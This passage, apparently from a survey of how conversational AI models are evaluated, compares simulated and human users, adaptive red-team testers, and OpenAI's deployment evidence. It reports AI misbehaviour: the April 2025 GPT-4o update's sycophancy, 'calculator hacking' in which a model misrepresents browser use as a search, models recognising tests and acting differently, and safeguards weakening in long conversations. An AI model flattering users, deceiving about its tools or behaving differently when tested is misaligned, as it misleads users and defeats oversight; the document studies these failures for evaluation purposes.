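ECE is the average gap between the assistant's success rates with simulated and human users, calculated over groups of tasks of similar difficulty. MAE is the average difference between simulated and human ratings of the conversation, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The index was 92.7 when Zhou and colleagues compared the groups of people with one another, and 76.0 for the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1. Prompted simulators tended to supply too much information at once. When something went wrong, they tended to try another approach politely, while people were more likely to complain. The simulators' behavior made the assistant's job easier: it succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people, but at a higher rate with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

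UserLM, which did well in free conversation, scored only 62.0 here and sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. The assistant succeeded less often with each of the four specialised simulators than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' difficulty in following complex role instructions, not to more realistic behaviour. Whether a prompted or a fine-tuned simulator works better may therefore depend on how many instructions the role requires.

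In a 50-task attempt to correct GPT-5-mini's behaviour, its instructions described how it differed from people. Some behaviours moved closer to people's, but the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

People considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that failed tau-bench's automatic outcome check, and a failure or only a partial success in 33% of those that passed. Later audits by other researchers also found faults in the benchmark's tasks and scoring. These problems make the exact success rates less reliable, but the comparison between simulators and people still holds because both had the same tasks and scoring.

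The participants were also acting, and someone paid to play a customer may be more patient than a customer whose own money is at stake. The main comparison used only one assistant, so it shows that simulators can inflate a score but not that they would rank two assistants wrongly. If every assistant gained 14 points, the order would stay the same.

### Whether a richer profile helps

Dou and colleagues tested the ranking question more directly. In 909 conversations, 107 crowd workers used nine assistants to get help with a maths problem or to write a document, and rated the assistants from 1 to 10. Simulated users then attempted the same tasks, and GPT-4o rated those conversations. The researchers grouped the maths conversations by assistant and difficulty level, and the writing conversations by assistant and document type. This gave 27 groups for each kind of task, and they compared the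 groups' average ratings.

The Spearman correlation between simulated and human ratings was 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for documents when the simulator had basic instructions to reason and then write as the user. Adding a detailed user profile raised the correlations to 0.77 and 0.70. The best profile for tutoring described only how the person interacted, such as whether they asked for clarification or pushed back. For documents, the best profile also included what the person knew, what they wanted in the text and how they wrote.

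Some of the remaining error came from the rater. GPT-4o's ratings of conversations with real users correlated with those users' own ratings at 0.83 in tutoring and 0.89 in document writing. Replacing people with simulated users therefore lowered the correlation by 0.06 in tutoring and 0.19 in document writing.

These profiles had a large advantage because GPT-4o had extracted each one from the real conversation that the simulator was meant to imitate. Liu and colleagues instead tried personas that a model had invented to suit the task, such as an adult with newly diagnosed diabetes. These made the simulators reveal even more about themselves, perhaps because an invented life story gave them more to talk about. For GPT-5.2, the distance from real users in personal details rose from 58.0 to 91.5, and it also rose for the other two models. The two studies used different measures, but together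 they suggest that a profile helps when it records how someone really behaved.

Like the correlations with Chatbot Arena, those in *SimulatorArena* show little about whether simulated users can choose between two good assistants. In document writing, people gave similar ratings to all the assistants except two weak models from Microsoft's Phi-3 family, so much of the correlation may come from recognising those two. When Dou and colleagues used their best simulators to test 18 assistants, 17 had interaction ratings between 8.82 and 9.10 for document writing.

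### Testers that adapt to the model

Some simulated users are designed to test whether a model can be brought to show a particular behaviour, rather than to be typical, so they change their approach when the model doesn't show it. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), a simulated user has a persona and a hidden adversarial goal, and tries a new tactic if the assistant deflects the first. Every assistant is tested with the same simulator, Claude Sonnet 5, and the same settings, but the simulator's messages depend on the assistant's replies. Five experts chose the simulator from six candidates by rating how realistically each one behaved.

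Petri and Bloom, two open-source tools that Anthropic first released in 2025, automate this kind of audit. With Petri, a researcher describes a situation, an auditor model acts it out with the model being tested, and a judge scores the transcript. Bloom takes a description of one behaviour, generates its own scenarios and measures how often the behaviour appears.

A tester can also learn from one conversation to the next. In *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built one called EMBER from a small Qwen3 model. EMBER sends messages to the tested model, earns a reward whenever the reply shows the target behaviour, and uses reinforcement learning to succeed more often. They compared it with prepared tests from two existing benchmarks. In 73 cases, the tests check whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user wrongly objects. In another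 20, they check whether it forgets a preference the user stated earlier.

The table shows how often each approach produced the failure. For EMBER, it gives the better result from two versions, one that writes a single message and one that writes two.

| Tested model | Abandons a correct answer: prepared | Abandons a correct answer: EMBER | Forgets a preference: prepared | Forgets a preference: EMBER |
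| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.6% | 58.0% | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0% | 51.6% | 40.0% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.0% | 51.6% | 35.0% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.0% | 43.8% | 5.0% | 13.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.4% | 20.6% | 5.0% | 16.2% |

On the first task, four of the five models almost never gave in on the prepared tests but did so more often under EMBER. On the second, the prepared tests found more failures than EMBER in three of the five models. With only 20 prepared cases, each failure adds five percentage points to the failure rate, so the smaller gaps are uncertain. Adaptive testing is therefore a useful addition to a fixed set of tests, but it doesn't always find more failures.

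A high success rate for EMBER is good evidence that a model has a weakness, but it doesn't estimate how often users would see these failures. EMBER trained on the same 73 cases used in the first comparison, needed up to a few thousand exchanges with each model, and tended to settle on one kind of message that worked. When it trained on a single case, it still succeeded about 30% of the time on average against Mistral, so the weakness it found was not specific to particular questions. Success rates are harder to compare between models, because EMBER trained separately against each one and may have learned better against some than others.

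### Repeating the test with another simulator

*Lost in Simulation* (2026) kept GPT-4o as the assistant in tau-bench's retail tasks and changed only the model playing the customer. GPT-4o's success rate differed by nearly nine points depending on whether Claude Sonnet 3.7 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the customer. An absolute success rate therefore depends on both the assistant and the simulator, so one can't compare figures from papers that used different simulators.

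Some broader findings are more stable. Prompted simulators wrote much more than people in experiments by Liu and colleagues and by Dou and colleagues, which used different models and tasks. In tutoring, GPT-4o's ratings as the simulated user correlated with people's at 0.77, and three of the four other models reached about 0.73. When Zhou and colleagues repeated their study with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the assistant, the ranking of simulators by realism stayed largely the same.

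The check matters most when developers have trained an assistant with a simulated user, because the assistant may have learned that simulator's habits. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that testing such assistants with unfamiliar simulators reproduced a performance gap seen with people.

A second simulator can also show what a ranking depends on. In the earlier example of guessing versus asking, two simulators that corrected wrong guesses at very different rates could rank the models differently, and the tester would know to measure that rate in people. But if both simulators corrected only 10% of wrong guesses, both would rank the model that asks first, which would be the wrong ranking for a population in which 80% of people correct wrong guesses.

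Agreement between simulators is weak evidence when they share a bias, and most prompted simulators tend to be too cooperative. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes easy and hard cases. The report should say whether the assistants rank in the same order with people as with simulators.

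## Trials in which people talk to the models

Trials with people can show whether live users prefer the assistant that scores best on an offline test. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (May 2026), Joseph Suh and three colleagues scored differently trained copies of one model on a fixed test, then let people talk to the copies.

### The same assistants on WildBench and with people

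Suh and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, by reinforcement learning on simulated conversations. Two judge models graded each conversation as a whole. Only the simulated user differed between copies. For one copy, the role-play assistant, it was a larger chat model instructed to act as a user. For another, the user-data assistant, it was the same larger model after further training on messages that real people had written in WildChat.

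The researchers then compared the final replies that these assistants and the initial model wrote for WildBench's recorded conversations. Three judge models voted on whether each reply met each checklist item, and the reply that met more items won.

The live test had 283 participants, recruited through the website Prolific. Each participant chose a writing task, such as a blog post about learning a language as an adult, and wrote at least five messages. Two of the three assistants answered each message side by side, and the participant picked the better reply. At least 90 people compared each pair of assistants, giving at least 450 choices per pair. The table gives the first-named assistant's win rate, with 95% intervals in brackets.

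| Comparison | WildBench | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User-data assistant against initial model | 68.4% (65.8–71.0) | 58.1% (54.3–61.8) |
| User-data assistant against role-play assistant | 63.9% (61.2–66.6) | 57.3% (53.4–61.1) |
| Role-play assistant against initial model | 55.4% (52.7–58.1) | 50.6% (46.5–54.9) |

Both tests ranked the user-data assistant first and the role-play assistant slightly ahead of the initial model, although the role-play assistant's lead with people could easily be chance. A developer relying on WildBench would have picked the right assistant, but would have expected its lead over the initial model to be more than twice what it was with people (18.4 points above an even split, compared with 8.1).

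Sampling error is too small to explain the whole difference between 68.4% and 58.1%. But the two tests differ in several other ways, so the margins aren't directly comparable.

WildBench includes programming and mathematics, whereas the participants only wrote prose, but this difference in tasks probably doesn't explain the smaller margins with people. On WildBench, the user-data assistant's advantage over the role-play assistant was largest in creative writing, where it met 12.9 percentage points more of the checklist items. There was no clear difference in mathematics or programming. Limiting WildBench to writing would probably have widened the lead.

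People also judge differently from a checklist. Their choices are less consistent, which pulls any win rate towards 50%. Suppose participants made the same choice as the checklist 44% of the time and chose at random otherwise. WildBench's three win rates would then shrink to 58.1%, 56.1% and 52.4%, each within the interval measured with people. The 44% comes from fitting the first result, so this isn't independent evidence. But it does show that WildBench could have been right about which replies were better and still given a poor estimate of how often people would prefer them.

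In the live test, both assistants continued from whichever reply the participant picked at each turn. If the couple planning a trip to Lisbon picked Model B's question about their budget, Model A would also receive their answer and benefit from a question it hadn't asked. The test was interactive because the participants' messages depended on what the assistants wrote, but it compared the assistants' replies at each turn, not two separate conversations.

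The trial would have been more informative if it had included a fourth assistant, which Suh and colleagues trained without a simulated user. They had it write single replies to recorded WildChat histories and graded each reply separately. On WildBench it tied with the user-data assistant, winning 49.3% of their comparisons, but it may have been helped by WildBench having the same format as its training. When both talked to simulated users, the user-data assistant got higher grades with all five simulators, by 0.9 to 2.2 points out of 100. These gaps are small, and nobody tested the fourth assistant with people, so it is unclear whether users would notice a difference that WildBench missed.

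### Rating each turn or the whole conversation

Suh and colleagues' win rates are averages over individual choices. The same votes could give different figures if they were counted by conversation. For example, an assistant that wins each turn with probability 58.1% would win most of the turns in about 65% of five-turn conversations, if the turns were independent. Choices by the same person are probably related, so the real figure would differ, but readers need to know whether a win rate counts choices or conversations.

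Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, compared several ways of collecting human ratings. They used BlenderBot, a family of chat models from Facebook that predates ChatGPT. Paid workers chatted with the models while playing a character, and each side wrote six messages. The main model had 2.7 billion parameters, and the researchers compared it with three others:

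- the same model without a minimum reply length;
- a version with 90 million parameters;
- a model of the same size with no training on conversation datasets.

In two of the methods, workers made a choice between two models, either at every turn or after reading two complete conversations. In the other two, they rated one model at a time, either after each reply or at the end, and the researchers converted the ratings into win rates. These are the main model's win rates when the question was which model the worker would prefer in a long conversation:

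| Compared with | Choice at every turn | Choice between conversations | Rating of every turn | Rating at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No minimum length | 74% | 77% | 55% | 58% |
| 90 million parameters | 49% | 56% | 59% | 60% |
| No conversation training | 93% | 70% | 64% | 71% |

In the first and third columns, the winner of a conversation is the model that did better on most turns, excluding the opening turns. Some cells are based on only a few dozen conversations, so gaps of a few points mean little, but the difference between 93% and 70% is too large to dismiss. Smith and colleagues suggest that people notice a reply that makes no sense in context more easily during a conversation than when reading it afterwards. Differences in length, by contrast, were much clearer when workers saw two models side by side.

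The result also depended on how the turns were added up. The main model won 80% of individual choices against the model with no conversation training. When the researchers left out the first turn and gave each conversation to the model that won more turns, the main model won 93% of conversations.

No method was best for every pair of models. Choosing at every turn shows when a model starts to do better or worse, but can miss the later benefit of a clarifying question. A rating at the end can reflect that benefit, although people may not weigh all turns equally. In the BlenderBot conversations, the final rating was more strongly related to ratings of later replies than to ratings of earlier ones.

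### Exam questions answered with a chatbot

A preferred reply may still contain a wrong answer, so some trials measure what people achieve with a model. In an early example from 2022, Mina Lee and colleagues introduced HALIE, a framework for evaluating people and language models together. They found that the model that performs best alone isn't always the best to work with, though their question-answering experiment had only 30 exam questions.

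*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) used 396 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. In the main study, 650 people answered some questions alone and others after chatting with either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. They had to send at least one message per question but could otherwise use the chatbot as they liked. The researchers also gave each question directly to the models 50 times.

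The researchers tested the models alone in two ways. In the letter-only format, which many leaderboards use, the model has to reply with A, B, C or D and can't work through the problem first. In the free-text format, the model can answer in any form, and a second model extracts its choice. The table compares the models' free-text accuracy with the accuracy of people working alone and of people who went straight to the chatbot.

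| Subject | Person alone | GPT-4o alone | Person with GPT-4o | Person alone | Llama alone | Person with Llama |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elementary maths | 78% | 99% | 92% | 81% | 88% | 86% |
| High-school maths | 41% | 85% | 70% | 45% | 64% | 62% |
| College maths | 28% | 73% | 52% | 40% | 41% | 46% |
| Physics | 55% | 97% | 84% | 46% | 62% | 67% |
| Moral scenarios | 73% | 72% | 79% | 79% | 49% | 72% |

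There are two columns for people alone because different participants used each model. Across the ten combinations of subject and model, letter-only scores differed from joint accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points, and free-text scores differed by 10. On high-school maths, for example, GPT-4o got 49% in the letter-only format with worked examples and 85% in free text, while people using it got 70%. Letting the model write out its reasoning removed about half of the error, so the restrictive answer format was part of the reason benchmarks failed to predict joint performance.

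GPT-4o still outscored Llama when people used the models, but by less. Its average lead was 25 points when the models answered alone, 9 when people went straight to the chatbot, and 5 when people first tried the question themselves. Some of this narrowing is expected, since people contribute their own knowledge whichever model they use. In the moral scenarios, people alone did far better than Llama alone, but leaving out that subject hardly changes the result. GPT-4o's lead is then about 25 points when the models answer alone and 9 when people go straight to the chatbot.

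The conversations show why GPT-4o lost more of its advantage. Chang and colleagues looked at more than 300 cases in which a person using GPT-4o submitted a wrong answer to a question the model always answered correctly on its own. GPT-4o had given the correct answer in only 36% of these conversations. In 43% it had given no clear answer, and in 21% it had given a wrong one. People often left out necessary details or asked a related but different question. They also caught some of the models' mistakes, especially with Llama, which made more of them.

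Only 34% of all the conversations followed the pattern that a benchmark assumes, in which the person repeats the question almost exactly, the model answers, and the person submits that answer. Laban and colleagues cite this figure as the share of people who gave the chatbot the complete problem, but that share may be higher, because some people presumably repeated the question and then rejected the answer.

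The study also prevented participants from copying and pasting the questions, because Chang and colleagues wanted to imitate someone who has a question in mind but no text to copy. For a student with an exam paper on the screen, the model's free-text score when tested alone may be a better guide.

ChatBench doesn't test a preference benchmark, because its offline scores measure accuracy on questions with known answers. It does show how much a person can change a model's performance when the task and the correct answer stay the same. Across individual questions, the correlation between the model's accuracy when answering alone in free text and the accuracy of people using the chatbot was only about 0.45. If the two accuracies had been equal on every question, the correlation would have been at least 0.88, even with random variation.

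### Medical advice

Medical self-assessment is harder because the user may not know which facts matter. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant read up to two of ten scenarios about everyday illness, written as if the participant were the patient. They had to choose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

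Three groups each had to use a different chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups produced 600 responses. Three doctors had agreed on the correct level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

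When the models received the full scenario and the questions directly, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. In every group using a chatbot, people named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing care, and the control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

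Much of the loss happened during the conversation. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of the conversations, well below their success rate when given the full scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with incomplete information. In seven of those, the user added symptoms later. The models also gave inconsistent advice. When two users described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

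Participants lost more of the correct conditions when they turned the conversation into an answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did only slightly better than if they had picked at random from the models' suggestions. The scoring may somewhat exaggerate the drop from conversation to answer, because one relevant condition was enough for an answer to count and participants listed fewer conditions than the models had suggested.

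Neither of two common substitutes for a human trial predicted these results. One was MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, from which Bean and colleagues selected 236 questions about the same conditions. The models usually passed, but their scores on a topic were largely unrelated to how well people using them did on the matching scenario. In several cases, a model scored above 80% while people using it scored below 20%.

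The researchers also replaced the participants with patients simulated by GPT-4o. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than people did. Across scenarios, their success at choosing care was only weakly related to people's, and their success at naming conditions was unrelated to people's. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right care in all ten attempts or in none, so their results varied much less than people's did.

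A chatbot can still greatly help some users. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 medical students worked through written cases with or without a language model. They ranked the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of answers with the model and 32.4% without it. For one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3% and 0%. Students may be better than the public at picking out the relevant findings and recognising a plausible diagnosis. The cases were also hard to diagnose without help, which left more room for the model to improve the results. The two trials differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of medical training.

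### Being pleased and being helped

None of these trials fully shows whether people prefer the replies that help them. Suh and colleagues recorded preferences between replies, but didn't report an independent assessment of the finished texts. The trials by Chang and colleagues and by Bean and colleagues measured accuracy, but participants didn't choose between two models' replies. A trial could measure both preference and helpfulness by having people compare two assistants during a task and then checking the results.

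People can prefer a reply for reasons unrelated to whether it solves their problem. One participant in Suh and colleagues' study liked a personal statement for its "obvious sections with bolded headlines", and such formatting also influences Arena votes. In the medical trial, one person explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident", but confidence may reassure a user without making the advice any better. Preferences are more informative for open-ended writing, where the user's satisfaction is a large part of the goal.

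Paid sessions also change how people behave. Suh and colleagues required an explanation of at least 12 words for every choice, and participants typically spent 78 seconds writing a message and 128 seconds choosing between the replies. Ordinary users rarely compare replies with such care. Participants in the medical trial had to find the important symptoms in a written scenario that included irrelevant details. A person with a headache knows how it feels but may also be frightened or in a hurry, so the trial could have made the task either harder or easier than it is in real life.

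Chang and colleagues tested the effect of money by comparing a pilot without bonuses to one that paid $0.10 for each correct answer. Accuracy was only about three points higher with the bonus. All of these sessions were short, so they couldn't show whether people learn to give a chatbot better information after using it for weeks, or stop using one that they liked at first.

Cost limits how many assistants a trial can include. Suh and colleagues paid 283 participants $10 each, or $2,830 in total, for three comparisons. Scoring the same three assistants on Arena-Hard would cost about $60, by its designers' estimate. The human results had margins of error of about four points. Halving these margins would take four times as many people, or roughly 380 participants and $3,800 for each pair of assistants. The training methods in many papers differ by less than four points, so a trial of ordinary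 size would often fail to detect the difference.

The models in the three main trials all date from 2024, and the one that Suh and colleagues trained was small even then. Their exact success rates are a poor guide to the assistants of 2026. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but are unsure whether the people using them would also do better. More medical knowledge alone wouldn't reveal a symptom that the user never mentioned. A model that asked about missing symptoms and explained which diagnosis was most likely might help more. Adding one such model to Bean and colleagues' trial would take about 325 more participants, paid roughly £730 in total.

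## Evidence from deployed assistants

People bring their own problems to a deployed assistant and may come back every day, so a developer's records can show effects that a short trial would miss. OpenAI has described in detail a ChatGPT update that passed its tests but that it withdrew within days. It has also begun using real conversations to predict how a new model will behave, then checking some of those predictions after release.

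### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. As well as flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains such updates by reinforcement learning with several reward signals. This one added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

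Changing the weight given to each signal can change which reply scores higher. In an invented example, a user asks about a weak business plan. A candid reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and user approval has the rest, the candid reply wins by 0.72 to 0.66. If the primary signal's weight falls to 60%, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.64.

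Before release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, had experts talk to the model, and ran an A/B test in which a small number of users got the new version. The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users. Two days after the release, it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the sycophancy, and the next day it began restoring the earlier version.

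The offline tests missed the sycophancy because none of the evaluations OpenAI used for release decisions tracked it. A fixed list of prompts, such as requests for opinions on obviously bad plans, could probably have caught some of it. This part of the episode shows a gap in what the tests covered, but it is weak evidence about whether offline tests can detect sycophancy.

The A/B test is more informative because it involved real users and still missed the problem. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, choices between two replies, and usage patterns. If people like being flattered, a test that counts their approval will record flattery as an improvement, however many people take part. The new reward signal also came from the thumbs buttons, so training and testing could share the same bias. OpenAI said in its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that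 it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

The expert testers came closest to noticing the problem, which is some evidence that open-ended conversation is a useful test. But a vague concern is easy to remember after a failure, and neither post reports how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well.

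OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and give interactive testing more weight. It also committed to blocking a release over problems with a model's behaviour, including deception and personality, even when the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It planned an extra test phase with volunteers for some updates.

The episode shows that an update can pass both kinds of test and still fail in use, but not how often this happens. OpenAI had released only five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and outsiders don't know how many others it had held back because of test results. The posts also give no figures for the A/B test, so outsiders can't tell how strongly users preferred the sycophantic version.

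### What usage logs can show

OpenAI noticed the problem by monitoring early usage and user feedback. Logs can record what people do after a reply, but the same action can have opposite meanings.

The number of corrections in a log depends on both how often the assistant is wrong and how often users point it out. Suppose one assistant guesses wrong in 50 of 100 conversations and 60% of those users correct it. Another guesses wrong in 30 conversations and all 30 users correct it. Both logs contain 30 corrections, but the first assistant also made 20 wrong guesses that nobody corrected. A rise in corrections could therefore mean that the assistant is making more mistakes or that users have become more willing to point them out.

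If the couple planning a trip to Lisbon stop writing, they may have a plan they like or may have given up. In Hong and colleagues' simulations, Claude Opus 4.8 had both the most satisfied exits and the most abandonments, but a log alone would have shown only many early endings. Conversation length is no clearer, because twelve messages could include several useful questions about the trip or several reminders about a budget the assistant keeps forgetting.

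Return visits cover a longer period, but a couple planning a trip might come back because the first plan was good or because the hotel it recommended had closed. People may also return to an assistant because it flatters them. Logs would be easier to interpret if users were also asked a question later, such as whether the trip stayed within budget.

Comparing logs from two models can also mislead because people choose which model to use. If they take harder tasks to the stronger model, it may receive more corrections despite giving better answers. An A/B test avoids this problem by assigning users at random, but comparing the periods before and after a release does not. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, examined how often OpenAI's models misbehaved in real conversations. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied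 more during one model's deployment than between that model and the next. Updates to the models' standing instructions may account for some of this variation.

### Long conversations in practice

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards were more reliable in short exchanges than in long ones. The model might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned suicidal intent, but give a response that violated its safeguards after many more messages. A test of only the first reply would miss this failure. The statement didn't include how often it happened.

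Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) described a new test made up of long conversations chosen because models were likely to fail on them. OpenAI estimated that its latest models remained over 95% reliable in longer conversations.

The same post allows a rare comparison between offline scores and estimates from real use. OpenAI had updated GPT-5 to respond better to people in distress. The table shows how much undesired responses fell according to three kinds of evidence. The offline figures are calculated from the published pass rates, which rose from 27% to 92% for mental health, from 77% to 91% for self-harm, and from 50% to 97% for emotional reliance on the assistant.

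| Area | Offline test | Real traffic | Clinicians' ratings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis, mania and related symptoms | 89% | 65% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 94% | 80% | 42% |

The offline test correctly predicted an improvement in all three areas, but overestimated it in two. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the test was built around cases where existing models weren't yet giving ideal responses, so its error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. The test and the traffic estimates agree on direction, but they aren't fully independent, because OpenAI used its own definitions of a good response in both. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o instead of the previous GPT-5, so their smaller figures don't necessarily mean they were stricter.

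OpenAI has since used simulated users to test its models in extended conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. It introduced these tests before releasing GPT-5.3 Instant. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on that model's safety testing, also includes mental health tests with simulated users.

Some tests now cover danger that only becomes clear over time. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that training and other updates improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. ChatGPT can also receive short notes about serious warning signs from earlier conversations. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without these notes. This suggests the notes didn't make ordinary replies worse,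 but a preference test on everyday chats can't measure how much they help in a crisis.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes conversations in which the user's harmful intention typically isn't clear from any single message. It also reports a test in which simulated attackers adapt to the model's replies over several turns. The attackers get up to $n$ attempts, and the model passes only if it resists all of them. If each attack had an independent 1% chance of success, the model would resist a single attempt 99% of the time but would resist all of 100 attempts only about 37% of the time ($0.99^{100}$). A single-attempt score can therefore make a model look much safer than it would be against a persistent attacker.

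In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, independent researchers also tested ten models across 48,540 simulated conversations of six turns each. The models avoided the specified harmful behaviour in 53.1% of the evaluations designed to detect it. A majority of expert reviewers agreed with the judge model in 83.3% of the cases they checked. These results describe how the models behaved, but measuring how that behaviour affects people would require following real users.

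*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared ChatGPT's chat interface with the API, which lets other software send messages directly to a model, and found very different results. A benchmark run through the API can therefore misrepresent what ChatGPT users experience, even if its conversations are realistic. In the chat interface, GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o and reinforced delusions less, although harmful behaviour remained substantial. The study also found that conversations with nearly the same average level of a behaviour could develop very differently from turn to turn, so an average doesn't show whether a model starts badly and recovers or gets steadily worse.

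### Replaying real traffic before release

Williams and colleagues tested a way to forecast a model's behaviour before release. They picked user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, deleted everything after each message, and had the unreleased model write the next reply. A grader model checked these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including producing disallowed sexual content and deceiving the user about a tool. After release, the same grader checked the new model's replies to real users.

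Like PersTurnBench, this is still a fixed-history test. The earlier messages include people's reactions to the old model, and the replay stops before anyone can react to the new one.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. If $f$ is the forecast rate and $r$ is the rate measured after release, the error is

$$\text{error} = \max\left(\frac{f}{r},\frac{r}{f}\right).$$

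OpenAI's research summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports a median error of 1.5, where 1 is a perfect forecast. If a behaviour occurs 10 times in 100,000 messages, a forecast with that error would be about 7 or 15.

The replay predicted whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common better than a set of hard prompts did. Those prompts came from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. Among rates that changed by at least half, the replay got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases and the hard prompts in 7. Both tests were offline, so the choice of conversations made a large difference even without a live user.

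The replay did less well against a simple forecast that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model, a comparison Williams and colleagues had specified in advance. The replay was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but not on average ($p = 0.66$). Many of the rates had hardly changed, which favoured the simple forecast. The replay was closer for 8 of the 11 rates that changed by at least half, but a developer can't know before release which rates those will be.

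The largest error involved "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 messages, but the actual rate was 35.2.

The fixed histories don't seem to have caused most of the large errors. To check, the researchers had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its own deployment as well as from GPT-5.2's. They concluded that, with a perfect copy of the real system, the largest error would have been about 2.5. Larger errors came mainly from differences between the replay software and the system people used. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve the forecasts.

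This is evidence that a fixed history can be good enough for some purposes. However, the models were closely related and the grader labelled only one reply at a time, so the result supports using replays to estimate how often a reply breaks a rule, but not whether the new model helps more people finish their task.

Using real conversations also makes a test harder to recognise, which matters because models can often recognise tests and may behave differently as a result. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the items in each group of traditional tests.

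OpenAI now uses replays in its release documents. For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it replayed GPT-5.5 conversations with GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the new family. It forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and that disallowed responses about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. On the hard prompts, however, the share of replies without disallowed sexual content rose from 94.4% to 94.8%. The forecast changes could be partly noise, because OpenAI used a lenient significance threshold and didn't correct for testing several categories.

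An A/B test would need about 235,000 replies per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.05% to 0.07% at the usual 5% significance level, even if the replies were all independent. According to the system card, OpenAI couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the replay software.

Outside researchers cannot access these private conversations, but they can replay public ones. Williams and colleagues tried this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat. The average error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT traffic. The WildChat replays correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

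Even OpenAI's replays leave out some users and situations. The ChatGPT study excluded Enterprise customers, people who didn't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and conversations with file attachments. It also couldn't reliably measure failures rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

A replay also needs a clear point where the user stops and the model starts. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes voice models that listen and respond continuously, following pauses and interruptions as they happen. Cutting a transcript after a complete user message removes the model's choice between speaking and continuing to listen.

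## Tests in which time passes while the model thinks

Most interactive tests don't penalize the assistant for taking time to think. The software running a simulated conversation waits for the assistant's complete reply before it calls the model playing the user, so the simulated user can't show impatience, add a forgotten detail, or book a hotel elsewhere in the meantime.

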